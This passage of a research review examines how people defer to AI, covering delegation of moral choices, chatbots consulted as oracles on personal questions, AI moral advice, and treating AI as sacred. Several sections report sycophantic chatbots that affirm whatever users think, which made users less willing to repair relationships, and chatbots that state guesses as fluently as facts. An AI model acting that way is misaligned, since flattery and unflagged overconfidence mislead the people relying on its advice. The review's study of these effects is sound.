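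This is compatible with the evidence that people accept wrong answers from chatbots. An employee can see what is wrong with an unethical instruction without knowing how the system works. But a wrong answer to a reasoning puzzle looks right, and a person has to solve the puzzle herself to spot the error. Refusing a human manager may also feel more awkward than refusing a program. An AI supervisor could still lead people to do harm if its instructions look routine, as when it tells a clerk to reject an application because of a wrong score.

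### Handing over a moral decision

People sometimes want an AI to decide for them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) reports two experiments, run with the economist Nora Szech, in which 5,639 participants chose between two charitable donations. One was $5 for a mosquito net for one child, and the other was $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the choice, in some groups to an AI and in others to another participant, whose own decision would then count for both.

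In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated the decision when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.3% to a person. Most people in every group made the decision themselves. The higher rate of delegation to AI is surprising because earlier studies found that people object to machines making moral decisions. Those studies mostly asked people to judge hypothetical cases as outsiders, while these participants had to make the decision themselves unless they delegated it.

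Hüholt argues that AI gives people an easy way to shed responsibility. Her evidence comes from the second experiment, where some participants made choices that could lead to a real donation and others made hypothetical ones. Real consequences increased delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7%, but reduced delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. Participants who delegated also felt less responsible than those who did not, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale when the delegate was an AI and 0.76 when it was a person. But participants chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to do so.

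She also thinks people adjust their beliefs about AI to justify delegating to it. People who could delegate to an AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation could be real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. She assigned people to these groups at random, so their existing opinions are unlikely to explain the difference. The effect is small, though, and having a real decision to make may have led people to consider the AI's strengths more carefully.

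The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit her account less well. Among those who delegated to the AI, 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a person. Because more people delegated to the AI, these percentages amount to about 13 and 12 people, respectively. The larger difference was in how many expected the delegate to make a better decision, about 30 people with the AI and one with the human.

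The extra people who chose the AI seem to have deferred to what they believed was better judgement. Hüholt would reply that this belief is itself the excuse, since participants knew almost nothing about the AI. It actually imitated people like them, because she had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. Both explanations may be partly right, and people's accounts of their own motives cannot settle the question.

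People who delegate may also escape some blame. Hüholt cites a 2021 study in which decision-makers who had delegated a task to a machine received less punishment for a bad outcome than those who had delegated it to a human. A manager who expects this has a reason to let a program choose whom to dismiss, even if she thinks her own judgement is better.

### The case for deferring

Some deference to AI is reasonable. Zagzebski's pre-emption thesis, under which an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons, can draw support from the authority's track record. Suppose that a program is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions in some field, that a user is right on 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of the questions:

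- The program alone is right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of them.
- The user alone is right on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of them.

The program is therefore right in about four out of five disagreements. If the user always keeps her own answer when they disagree, her accuracy drops from the program's 90% to her own 70%. If she keeps it in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy is 80%. Overriding the program helps only if she can pick out the disagreements in which she is probably right. Feeling sure helps her do this only if she is right more often when she feels sure.

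This seems to conflict with the formula for the best weight on advice. That weight is always below 1, so in principle a person who knows how accurate she and the program are should always give her own estimate some weight. A defender of pre-emption can answer that people don't know how accurate they are and tend to overrate themselves, as the allocators at Tapestry did when they overruled the simple forecast. Setting their own reasons aside may then make them more accurate than weighing them against the program's advice.

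Pre-emption also does not stop the bank clerk from correcting a mistyped income, because she can do that without claiming to predict repayment better than the program does.

In 2025, the philosopher Hauswald extended the idea of epistemic authority to machines. According to Alnasser and colleagues, he argues that an AI can be an authority in a functional sense because people relate to it as they do to a human expert: it knows more, they cannot follow its reasoning, and they defer to it. This avoids the question of whether a chatbot has beliefs. It does not show that a particular chatbot deserves deference, since people can also defer to a source that is usually wrong. Shaw and Nave use the critical-sounding term "surrender", but they accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

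### Users cannot see where a system is reliable

A model's track record is a reliable guide only if the user knows that it applies to her question. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They often answered correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. A user who had already received five correct answers would have good grounds to trust the wrong answer to this one.

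This can happen with human experts too, but they give more warning. A lung specialist asked about a rash will often say that it is outside her field. Chatbots tend not to say that they do not know, and they word a guess as fluently as a well-established fact. Users also cannot rely on their own confidence, because in both sets of experiments people who used AI became more confident whether or not it was right.

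Feedback did not fully stop participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment from following the chatbot's errors. They learned after each question whether they had been right, but still followed more than half of the faulty answers. Because the errors were random, participants could recognise one only by solving the question themselves, which is the work that deferring to the chatbot is supposed to save them. Real chatbots' errors are less random, so an experienced user may learn to expect mistakes about, for instance, minor details in obscure films.

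Deferring to AI may also weaken people's ability to check it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study in which doctors who used AI during endoscopies (examinations with a camera inside the body) became worse at them without it. A hospital could accept this if the AI were always available and always better than the doctors. Otherwise, it needs doctors who can notice when the AI is failing, and they may lose that skill because the AI usually works.

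### Nobody answers for the chatbot's word

Reliability may not be enough to make a source an authority. On one view of testimony, a doctor who tells a patient that she is ill vouches for the claim. The patient can ask for the doctor's reasons, blame the doctor for carelessness and perhaps sue. A chatbot cannot vouch for anything in this way. For example, it often apologizes and repeats the claim in the same reply. The models that Alnasser and colleagues tested on health advice responded to 57% of challenges by referring the user to someone else, such as a doctor. This may be good advice, but it leaves no one vouching for the original answer.

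People who accept Hauswald's functional account can point out that nobody vouches for a thermometer reading either, yet a patient can believe it because thermometers are accurate. The comparison is partly fair, but a manufacturer has tested the thermometer for one purpose and is liable if it is defective. Chatbots answer questions on every subject, and nobody can have tested them on each one.

Chatbots sound more like people than like instruments. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people normally take coherent, responsive language as a sign of a mind, even when they know a computer produced it. People may therefore treat a chatbot as a trusted expert and expect the care an expert owes them. If the chatbot gave its answers as a table of probabilities, users might trust them as they trust a weather forecast, which they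 know can be wrong without anyone having broken a promise.

Somebody can still take responsibility for an answer by checking it before passing it on. Many rules on AI rely on this by requiring a human to review a system's decisions. Hüholt's experiments suggest that such rules may fail for the hardest decisions, because a reviewer who finds it painful to decide has a motive to believe that the system's judgment is better than their own.

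## Consulting AI as an oracle on personal and moral questions

Someone uses an AI as an oracle when she asks it to settle a personal or moral question that has no checkable answer. "Should I leave my partner?" is an oracle question because she can never compare the life she chose with the one she turned down, whereas she can check the time of the last train against a timetable. Researchers who study deference with reasoning puzzles can count how often people follow a wrong answer, but with oracle questions they have to look at how people ask and whether the answer changes their minds.

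People can consult an oracle without revering it. People who toss a coin to choose a restaurant have no feelings about the coin, and a man who asks a chatbot whether he was rude to his sister may think of the chatbot as a handy program.

### What people did with older oracles

At Delphi in ancient Greece, a priestess in a trance gave answers that people believed came from the god Apollo. Many were ambiguous, so the asker had to work out what they meant. In the best-known story, King Croesus was told that if he attacked Persia, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, argue that people benefited less from the response than from putting their question into words and noticing how they reacted to the reply.

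The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s, described a less ambiguous oracle. An operator gave a chicken poison and asked a question, such as whether a certain man had bewitched the client's wife. The chicken's death might mean yes and its survival no. The operator then dosed a second chicken with the meanings swapped, and the verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other lived.

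When both birds died or later events contradicted the verdict, the Azande said that the poison was bad, someone had broken a taboo, or witchcraft had interfered. Each explanation made sense given their other beliefs, and none cast doubt on the oracle in general. Evans-Pritchard wrote that he ran his own household by the poison oracle while he lived among them and found it as satisfactory as any other way.

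A chatbot user can make similar excuses, such as that she worded the question badly, left out a detail or should have paid for the better version. No study seems to have measured how often people reason like this about AI. The nearest evidence is on whether an AI's past errors make people trust it less. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, conclude from three experiments that people decide whether to defer to each response separately, not on the basis of a model's past performance. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiments, people's confidence also did not fall significantly as they saw more faulty answers.

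If people generally judge each answer afresh, a chatbot can keep its authority without anyone explaining away its mistakes. The Azande had to explain their oracles' failures because they noticed them, but someone who judges each answer separately has less to explain. Many questions people ask an oracle also never produce a clear failure.

### Asking for a verdict or for help in reaching one

Two people with the same problem can ask a chatbot for different things. Cheng and colleagues divide requests into four tasks. For each, they describe an oracle role, in which the user lets the AI make the judgement, and a non-oracle role, in which the AI supplies material for the user's own judgement.

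| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: does this text mean she is upset? | Contextualizer: what are some ways to read this text? |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: was my manager unfair to criticise me? | Deliberator: what would make such criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: plan my evening for me | Strategist: what could I do this evening? |
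| Writing | Ghost-writer: write a text saying I can't come | Editor: make my draft warmer but still firm |

A definition of "oracle use" that includes ghost-writing is broader than the ordinary idea of an oracle. Someone who has already decided to stay at home and asks a chatbot to write the apology is not asking it to decide anything important. Figures based on this definition therefore include many routine emails.

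To apply the scheme to thousands of messages, the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assign each one to a role or to a ninth category for everything else. Two human experts labelled a sample of 219 messages, and they agreed with each other and with the model on roughly 70% of them. If labels were random, two labellers would agree about 11% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

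κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.11) ÷ (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.66

A value of 1 would be perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.66 substantial, but trained people still often disagreed about whether a message asked for a verdict.

### How often people ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues began with about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. They kept about 60,000 prompts with a personal or subjective element from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024. The other collection, ThoughtTrace, was gathered in 2026 and has 8,526 prompts and replies from 1,058 people. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of those from ThoughtTrace fitted any of the eight roles. The rest included coding, factual questions and fiction.

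More than 90% of requests to interpret or judge something took the oracle form, compared with about 45% of requests about what to do and a little over half of requests in writing tasks. The first figure may reflect the way people ordinarily phrase questions in English as much as their reliance on AI. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as a request for a verdict, while "List common reasons for procrastination" does not. Hardly anyone phrases a question the second way, and a person who types the first may only want ideas.

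In WildChat, requests for interpretations and evaluations grew as a share of personal questions, while requests for options fell. But WildChat ends in May 2024, and when the researchers counted all prompts, only the growth in requests for interpretations remained statistically significant. In ThoughtTrace, people under 34 asked for verdicts more than older people did, and men asked for them more than women did.

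People who volunteer their chats to a public collection may behave differently in private, so the researchers also built a tool that analyses a person's chat history and shares only the labels with them. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified, mainly by regularly using ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters, and 52 completed the study. They donated labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

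The share of their personal questions in the oracle form rose steadily over the period, with a correlation with time of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfectly straight rise. Requests for decisions and interpretations grew, while requests for options shrank. Oracle requests also rose from 7.3% of all messages in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The starting figure is also unreliable because the first period contains only 82 messages from three people, so 7.3% is about six messages.

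Among these 52 people, who were heavy users from the start, the odds that a message about work asked for a decision rose by about a third each year between September 2024 and August 2026. There was no such rise for messages about relationships. In both areas, people asked for evaluations more often and for ghost-writing less often.

### People misjudge their own use

Before seeing the analysis of their logs, participants ranked the roles they had used AI in from most to least frequent. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common role. Across the group, "decide what I should do" ranked fourth in the self-reports but first in the logs. Laying out considerations for a judgement ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the logs.

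Nearly everyone (51 of 52) accepted the report as accurate, and two thirds said it surprised them. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" wrote one. Another noticed that she asked for decisions mainly when she was stressed and went back to working things out herself once life settled down. Nineteen said they wanted to rely less on AI for verdicts. But 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, while 23 thought they used it too much, and only a minority wanted it to leave the conclusions entirely to them.

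The gap between what users remember and what the logs show could come from forgetfulness or a flattering self-image, and partly from different ideas of what counts as asking for a decision. A user who types "What should my fitness goals be?" may remember wanting options to think about, but the classifier counts it as asking for a decision. The tool also sorted people's habits under the headings "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather see themselves under the second.

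### Whether the user or the chatbot starts it

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what leads people to ask for verdicts. The participants were 520 Americans who were undecided about something, such as whether to take a job offer or contact a lost friend. About half discussed the decision with an AI (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro). The others believed they were talking to another participant, who was actually one of the same models playing a human.

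In the AI group, 20.0% of messages asked for a verdict, compared with 11.1% in the other group. The researchers take this as a sign that people come to AI with different expectations, but their own follow-up analysis weakens that reading. In the first message, written before any reply, the rates were 29.7% and 26.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap appeared only in later messages, when the two groups were getting replies in different styles. People probably respond to a partner who writes like a fellow participant by trading stories, and to a standard chatbot by asking another question.

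Expectations may still play some part. Before the conversation, people in the AI group completed a metaphor for AI, and those whose metaphors were warmer were more likely to ask for at least one verdict. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who like AI ask it for more of everything, not just verdicts.

A second set of logs offers better evidence that the chatbot's behaviour matters. In a three-week study, 1,015 Americans talked regularly with one of three chatbots, assigned at random. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, the contrary one contradicted the user, and the balanced one did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the contrary one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

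Flattery can't be the whole cause, since a contrarian chatbot had the same effect. Both chatbots took sides, and users seem to have responded by asking for more rulings. They asked the sycophantic chatbot more questions about what things meant, and the contrarian one more questions about whether something was right. The effect is small, about one extra request in every hundred messages. Requests to the sycophantic chatbot also rose significantly over the three weeks. Requests to the balanced one trended upwards too, but not significantly, and the paper does not report a direct test of the difference.

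### Making a chatbot less like an oracle

Users can change the question. For example, an employee can ask what would make her manager's criticism fair instead of whether the manager was unfair. Cheng and colleagues also tested two changes on the chatbot's side, using prompts that models had originally answered with a verdict.

The first change added a line about the user's goal. Models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and more when told that the user wanted a quick answer. When they had to choose the goal themselves, commercial models assumed about half the time that the user wanted a quick answer, while small open models rarely did. A general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals made no difference.

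The second change was to train the model further on pairs of replies, one with a verdict and one without, to make the reply without a verdict more likely. This worked about as well as the added line, but an automated scoring model rated the resulting answers lower in quality. In a test with 198 people, those who chose the reply they preferred picked the retrained model's 46% of the time, while those asked to imagine wanting to reason for themselves picked it 53% of the time. Both figures are close to 50%, so people may not mind much either way. Still, a company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate ratings would have a slight incentive to keep the verdicts.

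### Moral advice from machines

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington launched Ask Delphi, a website that was an early test of how people would treat a machine that answers moral questions. Its model was trained on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, and the site replied to any question with a short verdict such as "It's wrong". According to Fortune, it received 3 million queries within a few weeks. The designers said they did not intend it as a moral authority but worried that users would see it as one. An article in The Verge said the name encouraged users to see it that way.

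The three million queries show curiosity more than deference. Many visitors were trying to catch the system out, and they soon found that a small change in wording could reverse its verdict. In an experiment published in 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues tested whether such inconsistent advice still sways people. They asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who judged a dilemma of the same type. People tended to agree with whichever answer they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Four fifths said they would have judged the same way without it, but this cannot be true of all of them, because people who read an argument for the sacrifice judged differently from those who read one against it.

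Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that later language models favour doing nothing over acting and answer "no" more often than "yes". If a man asks such a model whether he should move out, and then whether he should stay, he might get "no" twice. The Azande operator used a second chicken to guard against this problem, and a chatbot user can do the same by asking the question both ways round.

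Most people say they would rather have a human adviser. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes experiments from 2025 in which people distrusted AI moral advisers, particularly utilitarian ones, which recommend whatever does the most good overall even if it harms someone. Medical Economics reports that participants preferred the human even when the advice was identical. Much of this preference seems to depend on how the source is labelled. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a 2024 study in which people who did not know which answers came from a machine rated the machine's as more virtuous and trustworthy.

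However, AI advice can still influence people who distrust it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, a 2026 study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice. The shifts were larger when the advice was deontological, meaning that it treated some acts as wrong whatever their results. Landes and colleagues similarly found that, in everyday dilemmas, people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but were equally persuaded by both.

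In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether an AI's recommendations sway people because of the reasons it gives. The model presented its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a bare recommendation did, while absurd ones may have put them off. Participants seem to have checked that the advice was not ridiculous and then accepted it. Such a check would not catch a plausible recommendation that was badly wrong for the person asking.

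### Religious people ask more often

Americans who prayed and attended services more often also tended to seek moral advice from chatbots more often, even though they could turn to clergy, scripture and prayer. Zheng and colleagues found this in two surveys, run in March and September 2025, in which participants rated how often they did each activity from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The correlation between religious practice and seeking advice was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, so differences in religious practice account for about a tenth of the variation in how often people ask.

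The researchers then divided this link into parts. In the first survey, each extra point of religious practice went with about 0.32 more points of asking chatbots:

0.226 (a general habit of seeking advice) + 0.067 (seeing chatbots as moral authorities) + 0.026 (unexplained) ≈ 0.32

How often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them AI or religious, accounted for roughly 70% of the link in the first survey and about 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are moral authorities accounted for just under a quarter in both. Seeing chatbots as humanlike and being deferential to authority explained nothing further once the researchers controlled for the general habit of seeking moral advice.

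On this evidence, most churchgoers who ask a chatbot about a quarrel also ask their friends. That fits poorly with the idea that believers are drawn to AI because it resembles a god.

The surveys measured everything at one time and by self-report, so the calculation relies on the untested assumption that religious practice produces the habit of seeking advice. People who tend to choose high numbers on survey scales would also appear to pray more, ask their friends more and ask chatbots more, which could inflate all three links.

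### Can a verdict help someone think?

People can ask for a verdict without obeying it. A man who tosses a coin to decide whether to move to another city, and is disappointed when it lands on "go", has learned that he wants to stay. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people's feelings about the result of a coin toss reflected preferences they had already stated. Someone could use a chatbot in the same way, asking "Should I go?" to find out whether the answer disappoints her.

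Some users describe AI as an aid to reflection. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analyses discussions on Reddit. One Buddhist with no suitable teacher nearby used a chatbot to make sense of a scripture, reasoning that AI was better than nothing. Another user said that talking to an AI companion was like talking to a version of oneself and helped with self-understanding, but warned that it was easy to become attached. People who post about their chatbots are not typical users, and their accounts can't show whether a diary would have helped as much.

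A coin toss is also a better test of a person's feelings than a chatbot's advice. The toss comes with no reasons, so she can only examine her own reaction, and the result doesn't depend on anything about her. A chatbot has read her account of the problem, which usually reveals which way she leans, and a sycophantic one will argue for the option she already prefers. She may feel relieved and take the relief as a sign that she was right. In earlier research that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

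The objection holds best for someone who has already thought about the question and treats the reply as something to react to. Many people probably do this some of the time, but their chat logs would look the same as those of people who simply obey. A woman who asks "Should I take the job?" might accept the offer on the chatbot's word, might have signed the contract that morning and want reassurance, or might plan to ask her mother the same question at dinner. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method records how people ask questions and not what they do with the answers.

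*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that recruited 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve as a result. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up two weeks later, and the figure was 60% even for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

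These are self-reports, and some of the advice may have matched what people already planned to do. To separate influence from agreement, researchers have to record what people intend before the chat. The 520-person experiment did this for one short conversation. Participants' leanings shifted by almost the same amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a person. Those who asked for at least one verdict shifted more than those who asked for none, though they may have asked because they were less sure to begin with.

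## Treating AI as sacred

People treat something as sacred when they set it apart from ordinary things, put it beyond ordinary questioning and link it with a higher power. Coming to treat something this way, called sacralisation, goes further than deferring to it. A woman who accepts what a chatbot says about her partner has deferred to it, but she does not hold it sacred if two bad answers would make her stop using it. If she did, she would be more likely to explain the bad answers away and to take offence when friends mocked it.

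The legal scholar Razmetaeva uses a looser definition in *Sacralization of AI*. She argues that people already sacralise AI because they do not know how it works, are not allowed to touch its code and never know enough to doubt it. These conditions also apply to an electricity substation, which nobody considers sacred. Few people could explain how one works, breaking in is a crime, and householders cannot dispute its settings. Razmetaeva adds that people see AI as almost divine, which would supply the link to a higher power that these conditions lack. Her evidence for this is thin, and includes remarks such as "My computer deleted my document somehow", which is how people complain about any machine.

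### From metaphor to worship

Religious talk about AI ranges from jokes to churches, so it helps to separate five grades of it.

| Grade | Example | Evidence that would place someone there |
|---|---|---|
| Religious metaphor | "The algorithm smiled on me today" | She uses religious words but denies any literal meaning when asked |
| Awe | Finding it magical that a program can write a love poem | She reports wonder at something she cannot take in |
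| Belief in superhuman knowledge | Thinking that an AI knows the purpose of her life | She thinks it knows things that no human could know or has ever written down |
| Belief in a deity | Thinking that an AI is a god, or that a god speaks through it | She says so seriously, in private as well as in public, and acts on it at some cost |
| Organised worship | Praying to an AI with others | Her group has members, meetings or donations that an outsider can count |

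The anthropologist Beth Singler wrote in 2020 about the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which people post when, for example, a social media platform has shown their video to a large audience. *Prompts and Prayers* (Chereș, Groza and colleagues, 2026) takes the phrase to capture how some people treat the output of algorithms as if it carried divine authority. By itself, though, the phrase is only a metaphor. Always posting videos at seven in the evening to please the algorithm proves little either, because a ranking program may really favour some hours. A video maker who thought the algorithm had rewarded her for being a good person would be closer to treating it as sacred. But people who use the phrase as a joke may still believe it, just as some people touch wood with a smile and feel uneasy when they forget.

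The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus?* quotes the podcaster Joe Rogan asking whether Jesus could return as artificial intelligence, and adding, "It reads your mind, and it loves you." His remarks are more than a figure of speech, but he was speculating about the future, and they do not show that he thinks any existing AI is divine.

Religious texts can also exist without any believers. Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, describes Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks as well as write. Humans were welcome to observe. The agents seemed to create their own religion, Crustafarianism. Chereș and colleagues mention similar exercises in which people asked chatbots to invent religions. One result was "The Path of Luma", a faith about inner light and cosmic unity. Such texts show that a language model can imitate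 scripture, but they are evidence about sacralisation only once a human takes them seriously.

### Awe and knowledge of AI

Researchers have learned more from experiments about awe than about the higher grades. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose those who knew more about AI.

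The first study compared 27 countries. As a measure of AI literacy, it used a 2021 index of each country's AI talent, which combines figures such as AI-related job titles, programming activity and coursework. For attitudes, it used an Ipsos survey from late 2021 that asked people whether, for example, AI products make their lives easier. The average share of people who gave favourable answers ranged from 37% to 80%, and it was lower in countries with more AI talent:

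favourable answers (%) = 78.7 − 8.8 × ln(AI talent score)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the talent score was associated with a drop of 8.8 × 0.693 ≈ 6.1 percentage points. Adjusting for each country's level of development reduced the drop to about 3.6 points. This is weak evidence about individuals, because a country can have many AI engineers while most of its people know little about AI. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and the questions in the comparison were not about awe.

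The other six studies gave people multiple-choice tests about AI. Among 234 undergraduates, students who got ten more of the 25 questions right were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use a chatbot for written assignments. Two studies with about 1,000 people each also measured how magical AI seemed to participants. People who knew less about AI found it more magical, and this statistically explained their greater interest in using it. In one of these studies, they also reported more awe.

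Tully and colleagues compare AI to a magic trick, which loses its wonder once you know how the magician does it. Someone who hears that a program can predict how funny a joke is may think it must have a sense of humour, but someone who knows that programs find patterns in examples can see how it might make the prediction without one.

If this explanation is right, people who know less about AI should be keener on it only when a task seems to need something distinctly human. In the last study, 1,006 people considered either tasks of that kind or tasks that seem to need only abilities that humans and machines share, such as logic. People's preference for AI over a human fell by 0.12 points with each extra correct answer on a 17-question test of AI knowledge when the task seemed distinctly human, but rose by 0.08 points when it seemed to need only shared abilities.

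The researchers measured people's knowledge but did not try to change it, so they cannot say whether a course on AI would reduce awe. Their results suggest that awe comes more from having no idea what sort of process produces an AI's answers than from being unable to follow its steps. Engineers, for example, cannot trace a large model's answers, but they know that calculations on training data produced them. The results count against Keane and Tewari's view that AI gains authority because even its designers cannot trace its answers.

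People who knew less about AI also thought it less capable and feared it more, so awe of AI does not naturally lead people to believe it has superhuman knowledge.

### Reminders of God

Thinking about God may make people more open to AI even if they don't consider it sacred. Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright tested this in eight experiments published in 2023. According to *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, they prompted half of the participants to think about God. Some wrote about what God meant to them, and others heard religious music in a dentist's waiting room. These people were more willing than the other participants to consider an AI's recommendations on things such as films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners.

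Cutright's explanation is that even people who are not religious associate God with power and vastness, and that awe of the divine makes people feel that humans are small and fallible. This reduces a human adviser's advantage over a machine. She says that people never came to prefer AI, but that in many situations their preferences moved closer to 50/50.

On this account, the reminder lowers people's opinion of human advice rather than making the AI seem divine. Other sources of awe, such as a view of the Grand Canyon, should have the same effect. One team ran all eight experiments, so the finding needs independent replication. In the experiments, religious people were also generally more favourable to AI recommendations than non-religious people. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that religious Americans more often ask chatbots for moral advice.

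### Believing an AI and believing a horoscope

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared belief in AI with belief in astrology. The researchers showed 238 people invented predictions about how they would behave as investors, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. To make the predictions seem personal, the researchers first had participants complete fake assessments and play a simulated investment game.

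People who believed the horoscope were also more likely to believe the AI. People who scored 20 points higher on paranormal belief, where scores ran from 15 to 95, also rated the AI's predictions as more valid, by about 0.4 points out of 7 on average. An analytical thinking style made no clear difference.

Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", but a more ordinary explanation could be that some people accept any statement about themselves. Belief in the AI's predictions correlated more strongly with belief in the personality predictions than with belief in the horoscope. Participants also favored good news. Those who received gloomy predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid than others rated cheerful ones, whereas the gap between AI and astrology was only 0.66 points. The study is evidence of credulity, but it did not test whether anyone thought the AI was in touch with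 a higher power.

### The chatbot as guru

People who believe a chatbot has superhuman knowledge may relate to it as followers do to a charismatic leader. According to *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026), a chatbot can feel extraordinarily insightful because it replies almost instantly, adapts to the user's circumstances and recalls earlier requests. It also confidently answers questions that have no correct answer, such as what a person's suffering means. A chatbot would win followers one at a time, unlike a human guru, whose followers recognise the guru's gifts together.

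The sociologist Francis Lim calls AI's religious authority "generative charisma". The Polish site GeekWeek reports that he attributes it to the captivating content AI generates, the trust that grows out of personalised replies, and a fascination that comes and goes. His theory covers how such authority could arise, but not how many users feel it.

The comparison with Weber's prophets and war leaders has limits. Those leaders demand sacrifices from their followers, whereas chatbot users pay for a subscription at most. A user who finds a chatbot perceptive may also think only that it is well read. However, Singler said in TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* that users often treat chatbots as all-knowing and even credit them with "secret wisdom". To distinguish users who think a chatbot is well read from those who credit it with secret wisdom, a researcher could ask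 them whether it might know something that nobody ever wrote down.

Some chatbots get their authority from an existing religion. GitaGPT uses AI avatars of the Hindu god Krishna and bases its guidance on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. One user may revere the scripture and see the app as a convenient way to search it, while another may feel that Krishna is speaking to her. Only the second user belongs on the scale, but the two users' chat logs could look identical. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026) describes GitaGPT and ChatwithGod as businesses built around existential advice. The owners of these apps have little commercial reason to make clear the difference between searching a scripture and speaking to a god.

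### Churches of AI

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. Lynn reports in *They Are Building a Church for an AI God* that Levandowski registered it in California as a non-profit religious corporation and that the federal tax authorities gave it an exemption. Its founding documents committed it to the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Chereș and colleagues describe the church as relatively short-lived and peripheral.

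These filings show that the corporation existed and what its founder wanted, but not that anyone worshipped. Its god was also a superintelligence that nobody had built. Way of the Future is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to the AI systems they consult.

Wiener Zeitung's *Robotheismus* describes several other groups. The Church of Robotheism publishes a creed about an Eternal Code that is "begotten, not made", a phrase from the Christian Nicene Creed. Its followers hope to upload their minds to the cloud, which they call the Second Heaven, and for now they talk to chatbots to reflect on their thoughts. The Church of AI collects its members' data and wants to create an AI agent that will eventually control the group. The Christian Robotheism Church worships the Christian God and builds robots to help its elderly members. It does not belong on the scale because it treats AI as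 a tool.

The philosopher Claudia Paganini told the newspaper that the number of robotheists is growing rapidly, but the article gives no figures. A single person can put a creed on a website, so to check her claim, researchers would have to count the people who attend, donate or take part in rituals.

### What people write about AI and God

Chereș and colleagues looked for religious ideas about AI in six Reddit forums, five about technology or philosophy and one about Christianity. They searched for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI", and collected 2,051 posts and comments. A language model then extracted 7,857 religious or spiritual statements, and the researchers grouped similar statements into 29 themes. Some users claimed that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT.

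This shows that such claims exist but not how common they are, because the researchers searched for texts with religious wording. They argue that they did not impose a religious framing, because Reddit users chose the religious words themselves. That is true of the posts they found, but they would have missed discussions of AI without those words. Their search terms for prayer and ritual also included "I ask AI for life advice", which people could say without any religious feeling.

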